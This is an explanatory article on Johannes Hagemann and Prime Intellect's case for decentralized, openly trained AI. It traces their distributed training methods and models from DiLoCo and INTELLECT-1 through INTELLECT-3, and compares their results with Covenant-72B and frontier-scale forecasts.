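# Johannes Hagemann's case for decentralized, openly trained frontier AI

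## Who Hagemann is and what he argues

Johannes Hagemann is an AI engineer and the chief technology officer of Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company that trains open language models and sells other firms the tools to train their own. He co-founded it with Vincent Weisser, its chief executive. In its first year, the company trained a language model on computers across three continents, whereas most developers use a single data center. Hagemann argues that very capable AI should be widely distributed and openly built, so that no one laboratory or state controls it. This position combines a political claim about who should hold a powerful technology with an engineering claim about what many separate groups can build together over the internet. Hagemann's expertise is in the engineering, and Weisser has made most of the political argument in public.

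### From Aleph Alpha to Prime Intellect

Hagemann came to the subject by working on how to keep a large number of expensive chips busy. He was then at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and the Hasso Plattner Institute, a computer science institute in Potsdam. In *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*, Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues (2023) compared ways of dividing one model among many GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI. They timed a few training steps for models of 13 to 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on 64 to 256 GPUs, trying every combination of a chosen set of settings. They measured model FLOPs utilization, the share of a GPU's theoretical computing speed that training uses. The best layout reached 70.5 percent, on a 13-billion-parameter model. The fastest layouts generally split the model into as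 few pieces as memory allowed.

All of this took place on tightly linked machines. GPUs in the same server exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, and separate servers at 200 gigabits per second. Prime Intellect later tried to train over connections up to a thousand times slower than those between Aleph Alpha's servers.

Hagemann and Weisser announced the company in April 2024, with $5.5 million in seed funding. In its press release, Prime Intellect (2024) credited Hagemann with building Aleph Alpha's distributed training software from scratch and with a Best Paper Award for work at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. Weisser came from decentralized science, where he had helped start VitaDAO, an online collective, and had led product and AI at Molecule, a platform for intellectual property in drug research. Both lead investors, Distributed Global and CoinFund, specialize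 in blockchain ventures, which helps to explain the last part of the founders' plan. Weisser told Fortune that there was "no middle ground" between academics, who lacked computing power, and the Silicon Valley giants, who worked behind closed doors (Rowe, 2024, *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*).

### Why training gathers in a few places

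A language model begins as billions of parameters, also called weights, set more or less at random. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model reads a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The computer measures the error, then works backward through the model to find how each weight should change to reduce it. The list of corrections, called the gradient, is as long as the list of weights. A program called the optimizer applies the corrections, and the cycle repeats over trillions of words.

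Training a large model on one GPU would take far too long, and the model would not fit in the GPU's memory. Hagemann explained the memory problem in *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, an interview that he and Weisser gave to Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in February 2025. Training stores the weights and the gradient, and the optimizer also keeps more precise copies of both and two running averages for every weight. By that description, each parameter takes up about 20 bytes, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2,000 gigabytes before it has processed any text. The GPUs in Hagemann's 2023 experiments had 80 gigabytes each.

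Engineers therefore divide the work. In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the copies then combine their gradients. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs, so they must exchange results at every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its output to the next GPU. Large runs usually combine all three methods, which all depend on fast connections.

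Prime Intellect's *State-of-the-art in Decentralized Training* (2024) works through the example of a small model with one billion parameters, whose gradient takes up 2 gigabytes. Sending that gradient over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 16 seconds, and in ordinary data parallelism this happens after every step while expensive chips sit idle. The best links inside a data center carry 800 gigabits per second and would send it in a fiftieth of a second. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the slow connection would need nearly half an hour per step.

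So developers put their GPUs in one place, and the cost of doing that decides who can compete. The company wrote in 2024 that closed labs were installing clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Weisser recalled in the podcast that a start-up that needed 1,000 GPUs once had to sign a two-year contract, and that the biggest buyers got scarce chips first because they paid more and committed for longer. By early 2025, he said, anyone could rent 1,000 high-end GPUs on demand, but he reckoned that only a handful of clusters had 100,000 GPUs or more. When it released its first training software in July 2024, Prime Intellect concluded that this concentration of hardware had limited who could take part in AI development.

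### The argument in five premises

Neither founder has laid the case out step by step, but their statements fit together into a chain.

1. Very capable AI is coming. This is chiefly Weisser's premise. He told Labenz that he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, probably within a decade, with coding and mathematics falling early and messier fields later. Hagemann gave no date, though he spoke of open-source superintelligence as something to plan for.

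2. The worst outcome is that one actor holds it. Both men said so. Hagemann's remark survives in a garbled transcript, but the sense is clear enough: AI "needs to be widely distributed", and a world with only one superintelligence is the most dangerous. Weisser said much more. He fears that a few states and technology giants will hold the most powerful systems and shut most of humanity out, and he thinks a world government set up to prevent an AI catastrophe would probably be a bigger danger than the catastrophe.

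3. Access to finished models is not enough if only a few can train them. Some developers publish open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters. Fully open work also includes the code and the data. Weisser's view, according to AI Engineer's *Vincent Weisser*, a conference profile, is that downloadable weights mean little while a handful of companies control the infrastructure for improving them. Hagemann has a commercial version of the point, which he gave in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview from early 2026. Anthropic can tune its models to work well inside Claude Code, its own programming tool. The more popular that tool becomes, the less reason Anthropic has to make the same models work well for rival coding start-ups.

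4. Training can be spread out. Here Hagemann speaks from his own work. He is the last-named author of the report on INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-parameter model that the company trained across continents in 2024, and Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, presented it as proof that large-scale training "is no longer confined to large corporations". He also told Labenz that the giants were heading the same way. Nobody could yet power a 10-gigawatt cluster in one place, so he expected them to link several sites of about 500 megawatts.

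5. Therefore many people should build AI, and in the open. Both founders signed the announcement in which Prime Intellect (2024) declared that the power to shape AI "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few".

The third premise separates this position from ordinary support for open models. A company that releases its weights today can stop tomorrow, leaving people who relied on those releases unable to make the next model themselves. The premise also depends heavily on the fourth, since a right to train is worth little to people who cannot afford to.

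Showing that AI should be developed this way, and not only that it can be, requires arguing that openness is safe. Weisser made nearly all of that argument. He said that published code and weights let outsiders find and fix faults, that most people will use AI lawfully, and that nobody can defend against a superhuman system without having one too. Not all of this can be attributed to Hagemann. He told Labenz that he was "pretty much aligned" with Weisser's opening statement, which concerned broad access. Weisser's harsher remarks about regulators came later, and Hagemann neither endorsed nor disputed them. Hagemann's own point about regulation was that a government could not control AI by guarding one location, because even the largest labs would have their machines in many.

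Hagemann has little record as a political writer. Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs, lists "Johannes" as the author of a February 2025 funding announcement. It contains a promise to let anyone build frontier AI (models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time), but little argument for doing so. His fullest later statement, at the end of the Sequoia interview, is about markets. He does not want a world in which the future value of AI is "just owned by the big labs", and he hopes to protect entrepreneurs and established companies. In 2025 he warned of a single superintelligence, and a year later he warned that a few labs would "steamroll" everyone else's business. The two worries are compatible, but tools that protect businesses from the big labs may do little about the danger of a single superintelligence.

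### The four-part plan and the fate of the protocol

In April 2024, the founders announced a four-part "Masterplan". The company would gather GPUs from many suppliers into one market, write software for training across scattered machines, use both to train open models with outside collaborators, and finally launch a protocol for contributors to own those models jointly.

The market came first, and a test version was already running. Weisser compared it to Airbnb because the company would mostly rent out other people's machines. Software for distributed training followed within months, and INTELLECT-1 came after that. The company also helped train METAGENE-1, a model for detecting signs of new pathogens in wastewater. Labenz thought it was an unusually good example of a model that helps defense more than attack, because it handles only short fragments of genetic sequence and so cannot write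 a whole genome.

The protocol was the most radical part. In its press release, the company placed it "at the core" of the platform. People who supplied computing power, code or money would earn a share in the resulting models and a say in governing them, and licenses written into software would bring in revenue. In October 2024, Prime Intellect still had "Co-own intelligence" on its home page. Four months later, Weisser described to Labenz a nonprofit foundation and a token system modeled on Ethereum, a blockchain network that no single party can switch off. He would not commit to a timetable. Prime Intellect itself was an ordinary Delaware corporation, and until then people who lent machines to its training runs had done so as a donation.

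Engineers did build part of it. In Prime Intellect's published code, an orchestrator assigns jobs, worker machines run them in sealed-off containers, and validators check the work with random tests. These components address the problem of using strangers' computers, but none of them gives those strangers a share in a model. The company archived the code on January 27, 2026, according to the notice on its *Prime Protocol Development Setup*. Anyone can still read and copy the code, but development there has stopped.

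The company's language changed too. It renamed its April 2024 essay on "decentralized" training, which is now Prime Intellect's *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024). ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025), from a cryptocurrency news site, described the company as the builder of a peer-to-peer protocol. The company's own announcement of that round, Prime Intellect's *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025), now does not mention one. Neither does Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, from July 2026, when investors valued the company at $1 billion, according to Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026). The home page, Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence*, now offers to help customers train and run custom models.

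In June 2026, the posts listed on Prime Intellect's blog included no explanation of what had happened to the protocol. The company has most likely shelved it. Prime Intellect still publishes models and tools, so the part of the fifth premise about openness still holds. Collective ownership would have given contributors power over the models they helped make. The company has announced nothing to replace it, and now uses "own" to refer to a customer owning its model.

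### The opposing view

Skeptics can accept that training will spread beyond a single building and still deny that this will spread power. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes Microsoft, Google and other giants building linked data centers of a gigawatt each, which would let one company split a 10-gigawatt training run into ten manageable pieces. Training over the internet by many small contributors has lagged behind. Hagemann's remark about the giants' scattered sites fits this picture, since a run spread over ten sites can still have one owner. Other critics worry about what happens if he succeeds. Compute governance, the overseeing of AI by tracking or restricting the chips and data centers used to train it, works best when there are few sites to watch. Labenz pointed out to the founders that a government can fence off a giant data center but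 would struggle to shut down a worldwide network of small machines, and that nobody can recall published weights if a later discovery makes the model dangerous. These objections are in tension, because regulators would have less to fear from a network too weak to rival the big labs than from one strong enough to break their hold, which would also be hard to supervise.

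## Can large models be trained over the internet?

Experiments can test Hagemann's fourth premise, that developers can spread training over many sites. The obstacle is the exchange of gradients, which happens several times a second in an ordinary run, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home connections are far too slow for this. Assuming a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, Epoch AI calculates that each exchange would take about eight days for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. The run needs some 235,000 exchanges, so training would take about 5,000 years. Faster connections would reduce that time only in proportion to their speed. To train over the internet, engineers have to exchange data less often, make each message smaller, or both.

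### How DiLoCo works

Prime Intellect took its method from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it sent anything. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, which runs as a loop:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, usually 500, with a standard optimizer. The copies drift apart.
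3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result is the pseudo-gradient. It is as long as an ordinary gradient, but it records the movement of 500 steps.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer applies the average to the weights that all the sites started with. It uses momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so that a direction that persists from round to round gathers force.
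6. Every site takes the updated model and begins again.

If *k* sites start from weights θ and site *i* finishes with weights θᵢ, the average pseudo-gradient is Δ = (1/*k*) Σ (θ − θᵢ), and the outer optimizer moves θ to reduce this difference. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and two sites finish with 0.44 and 0.48. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. Subtracting that from 0.50 gives 0.46, halfway between the two sites' values, before momentum adjusts it. If the sites exchanged pseudo-gradients after every step and used plain optimizers, DiLoCo would be ordinary data parallelism. If they exchanged them only once, at the end, it would amount to averaging finished models.

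Nothing guarantees that the average of several drifting copies is a good model. Hagemann told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that DiLoCo's success was "a very empirical result". He added that the method works less well early in training, when all the copies are moving the same way and merging them adds little.

Douillard and colleagues mainly tested a model of 150 million parameters on eight sites. They measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same computing and data, while communicating 500 times less. When the sites communicated every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9 percent. Going from eight sites to 64 used eight times as much computing but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The largest model they tried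 had 400 million parameters, which was tiny even by 2023 standards.

### OpenDiLoCo

Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) then repeated DeepMind's work in *OpenDiLoCo* and published their code. They trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight workers (their word for sites) that exchanged updates every 500 steps. It finished with a perplexity of 13.73, almost the same as the 13.68 of ordinary data parallelism. Halfway through training, it was clearly worse than a conventional model, and it caught up only at the end, after 88,000 steps. DeepMind's run had caught up by about 64,000 steps, probably because it started from a partly trained model.

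They also scaled the method to 1.1 billion parameters, nearly three times the size of DeepMind's largest model, with four workers. Conventional training reached a perplexity of 10.52. DiLoCo reached 10.76 when the workers synchronized every 125 steps and 11.14 at every 500, so communicating less often now made the model measurably worse.

For a real test across an ocean, the team put one worker each in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, on connections of 127 to 935 megabits per second. The workers trained alone for about 67 minutes and then spent five minutes exchanging updates, or 6.9 percent of the total time. The run showed that the software worked over ordinary connections. But it used the 500-step setting, which had given the worse model in the comparison.

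### INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1, trained later the same year, was about nine times larger. Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 42 days, finishing on November 22, 2024. Thirty companies and individuals supplied the machines. The run began with four nodes, each a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and peaked at 14 nodes, or 112 GPUs, across North America, Europe and Asia.

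Contributors joined and left during the run, which would stop most training software. Jaghouar and colleagues report that when a new node joined, all the others paused for the 30 to 60 minutes it took to copy the current model directly from another node. The engineers had tried letting the others continue, but this caused small jumps in error during the new nodes' first steps. Since new nodes arrived only every few days, the team accepted the pause. Every node also sent a signal every two seconds, and the software dropped any node that sent none for six seconds. Each node held the whole model, so when one left, only its latest work was lost. However, when four of 12 nodes dropped out together, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy. Hagemann told Labenz that in the early days they had to repair unforeseen faults as they arose, sometimes with the whole run stopped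 for hours.

INTELLECT-1 cut traffic between nodes 400-fold compared with ordinary training using 32-bit gradients. Ordinary training would use four bytes for each of the 10 billion parameters, so the nodes would exchange 40 gigabytes after every step, or 4,000 gigabytes in 100 steps. INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged data once every 100 steps and rounded each number to 8 bits, or one byte, which made 10 gigabytes. Exchanging less often reduced traffic by a factor of 100, and rounding reduced it by a further factor of four. The 32-bit baseline somewhat overstates the saving. Prime Intellect's own earlier example of a one-billion-parameter model assumed 16-bit gradients, and compared with those the saving would be 200-fold.

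Even so, the exchanges slowed the run. Each node computed for 38 minutes between exchanges, and the time each exchange took depended on how far apart the nodes were.

| Location of nodes | Median time per exchange | Share of time spent computing | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange, for comparison | none | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
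| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.2% |

Training across three continents therefore reduced useful computing speed by about a sixth, not counting restarts and pauses for newcomers. That is a modest loss for people who could not otherwise assemble 112 GPUs.

The model's quality is harder to judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores 25 percent, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5. LLaMA-7B, a smaller model that Meta had trained on the same amount of text, scored 35.1, and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9. Llama 2 7B, trained on twice as much text, scored 45.3. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3, below even LLaMA-7B's 78.2. All of these Meta models dated from 2023. Further tuning raised INTELLECT-1's MMLU score to 49.9, just above the chat version of Llama 2 7B. But that tuning used outputs from Meta's Llama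 3.1 405B, so some of the gain came from the kind of large, centrally trained model that the project hoped to make less necessary.

More encouragingly, the outside research group Epoch AI estimated from INTELLECT-1's published scores that its general capability was similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model that was released at about the same time and took a similar amount of computing to train. The two models differ greatly in size and purpose, so this is only weak evidence that DiLoCo did little harm.

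### The limits Hagemann named

A proper test would have required training a second 10-billion-parameter model on the same text in one data center. Hagemann told Labenz in early 2025 that this would have cost too much for a small start-up. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of INTELLECT-1's modest performance was due to the method and how much to its data and limited training.

He also acknowledged a limit on the number of participants. In the company's tests, the method scaled well to about 16 workers. With more, the averaged signal became blurred, and training still worked but used computing less efficiently than a data center. He wanted hundreds or thousands. Epoch AI used results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) to estimate that going from one node to eight raises the training compute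 needed by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the compute by the same factor, a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much as a centralized one. Nobody has tested that extrapolation, but it shows why adding volunteers does not improve the model proportionally.

Hagemann also said that a model with 100 billion parameters would still generate too much traffic. Each exchange in INTELLECT-1's format would grow to 100 gigabytes. At the global run's speeds, sending it would take about 78 minutes, twice as long as the nodes had spent computing between exchanges.

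Memory also limited model size. Hagemann said the company could fit at most about 10 billion parameters on one node at the time. He preferred to fix this by moving the optimizer's data into the server's ordinary memory, which he thought would make room for about 100 billion.

No such trick would fit a large model on a home computer, so home users would have to use pipeline parallelism over the internet. Hagemann was "a bit bearish" about this. Machines would have to wait for one another at every step, so delays that hardly matter when sites exchange data once an hour would add up. The data passing between layers also grows with the length of the text, and developers were training reasoning models on ever longer texts. Pluralis Research, another company, has since weakened the objection. According to Epoch AI, it compressed this data by up to 100 times and trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model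 on a network of volunteers. That model is still smaller than INTELLECT-1.

### Covenant-72B and the forecasts

The largest step since INTELLECT-1 came from outside Prime Intellect. In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues reported in *Covenant-72B* that they had trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. Most of them work at Covenant AI, a group that builds on the Bittensor blockchain. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are newer and faster than the H100. At least 70 participants took part at some point, and each round combined updates from at most 20 of them, with an average of 16.9.

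They exchanged updates every 30 steps, more often than INTELLECT-1's nodes, but sent much less each time. From every block of 4,096 numbers in the pseudo-gradient, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The participant stored what it left out and added most of it to the next round, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent. Together with the 30-step wait, this cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400 compared with sending full 32-bit gradients at every step. The model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, but each exchange took only 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computing, so the GPUs were computing about 94.5 percent of the time.

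Covenant-72B largely removes the traffic limit that Hagemann described. Its cap of 20 workers is close to the 16 he mentioned, so it did not test his hope for hundreds or thousands. It also did not bring in home users, few of whom own a server with eight data-center GPUs.

Lidin and colleagues did let anyone with suitable hardware join their run without approval. They point out that earlier large runs, including INTELLECT-1, admitted only approved participants. Open entry required a defense against freeloaders and saboteurs, so a program called a validator tested a sample of the submitted updates to see whether each one improved the model. It also marked down any update that didn't help more on the participant's assigned text than on other text, since that participant had probably copied someone else's work. Useful participants earned rewards through the blockchain, much as Prime Intellect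 had once planned for its own protocol. The system still depended on one leading validator. Covenant AI's progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, explains that this validator kept the saved copies of the model from which latecomers started, and that validator failures could put participants out of sync.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B and 32.7 for INTELLECT-1 under the same test conditions. On HellaSwag, Covenant-72B trailed Llama 2 70B by 80.6 to 84.3. Llama 2 70B had nearly twice as much training text, but the two models also differed in the kind of text and the training recipe, so this comparison, like INTELLECT-1's, was not controlled. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark wrote that Covenant-72B "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026" and contrasted its roughly 160 chips with the tens or hundreds of thousands used to train frontier models.

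Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had been predicting such runs in his newsletter, *Import AI*. Just after INTELLECT-1 came out, he guessed that the first distributed run of a 30-billion-parameter model would arrive by April 2025. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 409*, declared the forecast confirmed when Prime Intellect began INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion parameters. That is generous, because INTELLECT-2 applied reinforcement learning to a model that others had already pre-trained, and reinforcement learning is much easier to distribute than pre-training. In the same issue, he predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. This forecast was more accurate. Covenant AI had started pre-training its 72-billion-parameter model on September 12, 2025, although the run was still going at the end of December.

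Covenant-72B appears to remain the largest model fully pre-trained over the internet. 0G, a blockchain company, has publicized a test of DiLoCoX, a DiLoCo variant, on a 107-billion-parameter model. But the company says the test lasted only 4,000 steps and ran on simulated one-gigabit connections.

### The distance to the frontier

Parameter counts understate the gap between models trained over the internet and frontier models. A common estimate of training compute is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By that rule, INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² operations and Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³, eight times as many. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest internet runs between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, a range that includes Covenant-72B and is about 1,000 times below frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

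Epoch AI also found that the computing power used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates held, the roughly 1,000-fold gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half. Internet training would then catch up around the end of 2030 or in 2031.

Bandwidth probably won't prevent large models from being trained over the internet. Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression of the kind Covenant AI uses would have let INTELLECT-1's network train a model eight times larger, and that exchanging data while computing continues could roughly double the size again. Epoch AI is less sure that decentralized networks can gather enough machines. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations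 in 100 days, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Covenant AI's network was already running at more than a third of Folding@home's peak speed in late 2025. Bitcoin, whose participants earn money, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum spent on AI chips would pay for a frontier training run by 2025 standards. Epoch AI estimates from these two precedents that the present growth could last three to six years. Only growth near the upper end of that range would close the gap, and that would require decentralized AI to attract investment on Bitcoin's scale.

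Recent growth has also fallen short of the trend of 20-fold a year. At that rate, the computing used for training would have grown more than 50-fold in the sixteen months between the end of INTELLECT-1's pre-training and the report on Covenant-72B. It grew eightfold. Two runs are too few to prove a slowdown, but they don't support a forecast that the gap will close in five years.

Open training has meanwhile grown larger by another route, donated computing power. In September 2026, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced a run on 18 trillion tokens that anyone can follow live. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the same rule of thumb gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B. Marin shares its code, experiments and training logs, as Hagemann would wish, but its computing power came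 from a single donor, the foundation of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chip maker Nvidia, and his wife, Lori.

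## Reinforcement learning and the turn to open tools

In early 2025, Prime Intellect shifted its effort from pre-training to a later stage of training that needs far less communication between machines. It announced the change in *Distributed Training in the Inference-Time-Compute Paradigm* (2025), along with a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 learned to do so largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores each complete attempt, called a rollout, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

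### Why RL suits scattered computers

Most of the time in RL goes to generating text rather than combining gradients. Hagemann explained on The Cognitive Revolution that a model might generate rollouts for 256 questions before the trainer made a single update, so each update followed minutes of generation, or hours if there were many rollouts. The machines generating rollouts don't have to communicate with one another. They need updated weights from time to time, and they send back text, which takes up little space.

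They also need less memory, about two bytes per parameter instead of 20, because writing uses no gradients or optimizer. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that is 64 gigabytes instead of 640. Labenz pointed out that hard problems further increase the share of computation spent on writing. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, it needs about a thousand rollouts to learn anything from it.

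Weisser called the new approach "perfect for a decentralized setting". Hagemann was more careful, saying that DeepSeek had not published how its machines communicated and that it was still very early.

### SYNTHETIC-1

The company began with the part of R1's recipe that doesn't require machines to exchange weight updates. Before RL, DeepSeek had fine-tuned its model on worked examples of reasoning, and anyone with enough GPUs could now use R1 to write more. On February 6, 2025, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1* (2025) invited outsiders to contribute machines. Two weeks later the company published two million responses that R1 had written on contributed servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The tasks fell into five groups, each with its own way of checking answers.

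| Type of task | Number of tasks | How the software checked an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 777,000 | Symbolic comparison with the known answer |
| Science and technical questions | 313,000 | A language model compared it with the most upvoted human answer |
| Coding problems | 144,000 | Test cases run in a sealed-off container |
| Changes to real software | 70,000 | A language model compared it with the programmer's actual change |
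| Predicting a program's output | 61,000 | Exact match with the real output |

The coding problems are less varied than their total suggests, because the company reached that total by translating about 36,000 problems, mostly in Python, into three more languages. More than a quarter of the tasks used a language model as judge, which is less reliable than a test case.

The company published everything, including the wrong answers, and selected about 900,000 good responses for fine-tuning. Responses had to be fully correct on mathematics and output prediction tasks, and score at least 90 percent on other tasks. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 800,000 of these responses easily beat a similar model trained on 114,000 examples, except in Python coding contests.

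Clark (2025), in *Import AI 399*, treated the dataset as proof of his prediction, made when R1 came out, that people would use the model to produce training data and the ability to build reasoning models would spread. Volunteers supplied the machines, but the reasoning came from a single source, a well-funded Chinese laboratory.

A sequel that July included much less powerful hardware, such as gaming cards. Contributors connected more than 1,250 GPUs within three days and generated four million responses, according to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025). The company split a newer version of R1 across several contributors' machines, each holding some of the layers. Hagemann had doubted that this arrangement would work over the internet for training large models, but it worked for generating text.

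### INTELLECT-2, step by step

INTELLECT-2 was the full test of RL on strangers' computers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of training QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 285,000 problems. About nine in ten were in mathematics and the rest were in coding. A correct answer earned one point and anything else earned zero. The engineers gave no partial credit for passing some of a coding problem's tests, because a model could then earn points by memorizing the public tests.

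At the start of each round, a contributor's machine downloaded the current weights and checked a central counter for the step that needed rollouts. A formula assigned problems based on the machine's address, the step and the machine's number of earlier submissions, so contributors could not choose easy ones. The machine then generated its answers. A full round needed 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems.

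The company next had to check whether the contributor had really run the model, since a cheat could save money by running a smaller or cruder one. It used a method called TOPLOC. As a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, and those numbers depend on its exact weights. The contributor's software stored a compact fingerprint of them every 32 tokens, which slowed the writing by about 1 percent. A validator, a machine the company trusted, then ran the finished text through the genuine model and compared fingerprints. Checking was up to 100 times faster than writing because a model can read a finished text all at once but must write it one token at a time. The fingerprints also tolerated small rounding differences between types of GPU.

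With TOPLOC alone, a contributor could write the text with a smaller model and then pass it through the real one to obtain valid fingerprints. The validators therefore also checked how likely the real model was to choose each token. The real model's own text consists mostly of likely tokens, but a smaller model's text also contains a cluster of very unlikely ones. The validators also rejected answers that broke off at an implausible point, since shorter answers took less computation to produce. They checked only a random sample of the work, but nobody knew in advance which files they would choose, and a contributor who failed a check was penalized and expelled.

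Approved rollouts went to the trainers, which compared the 16 answers to each problem and updated the model to make the better ones more likely. If all 16 were right or all were wrong, there was nothing to compare, and the system collected more rollouts. The trainers then sent the new weights to relay servers, and contributors downloaded them from there. The 62-gigabyte file took an average of 14 minutes to reach everyone.

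Contributors to INTELLECT-2 kept generating answers with older weights instead of waiting for the latest ones, so the trainers learned from answers that were at least two updates out of date. In an earlier test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues had found that a delay of up to four updates did no visible harm. The INTELLECT-2 trainers needed 21 or 22 minutes per round, and their GPUs were rarely idle.

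Contributors did about four-fifths of the computing, and anyone with suitable hardware could apply to join. The rest was centralized on the company's own trusted machines, which updated the weights, validated the work, distributed the model and assigned the jobs. The company therefore still decided what the model learned. The engineers decided against letting contributors pass weights directly to one another because this would have exposed each machine's internet address to the others. They planned to replace the central coordinator with a peer-to-peer network later.

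INTELLECT-2 barely improved on QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, it scored 78.8 percent to QwQ-32B's 76.6, a difference of less than one problem. On the 2025 contest the two models scored almost the same, 64.9 and 64.8. INTELLECT-2 gained 1.7 points on a coding test and lost 1.9 on a test of following instructions. It also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a length the user requests. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to their starting point, since Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with RL. That explanation is plausible, and scores on the training problems did rise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that strangers can generate usable training data, but it only weakly supports the claim that a run of this kind can produce a better model.

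### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

The next model did much better. Prime Intellect trained it in one place, although WIRED had reported beforehand that the company would use hardware in different locations. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), which lists Hagemann as its last author, states that both stages of training ran on a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs over two months. The cluster's 64 servers were joined by links of 400 gigabits per second, twice the speed of those in Hagemann's experiments at Aleph Alpha.

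INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. The company started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had published, instead of pre-training its own. Engineers first fine-tuned it on worked examples, many generated by DeepSeek's R1, and then applied RL in mathematics, coding, science, logic, web research and software repair. During RL, 16 servers trained the model while 44 generated rollouts.

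Z.ai had made its own finished model, GLM-4.5-Air, from the same base, which allows an unusually fair comparison of the two companies' later training.

| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 90.8 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 71.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 81.4 |
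| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 17.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 84.6 |

INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's version on all six tests. The company's broader claim that the model outperformed many larger frontier models holds mainly in mathematics. DeepSeek v3.2, which is more than six times larger, scored higher on the four tests outside mathematics, and Z.ai's newer GLM-4.6 scored higher on five of the six. None of the tests measured web research or software repair, although the training had included both.

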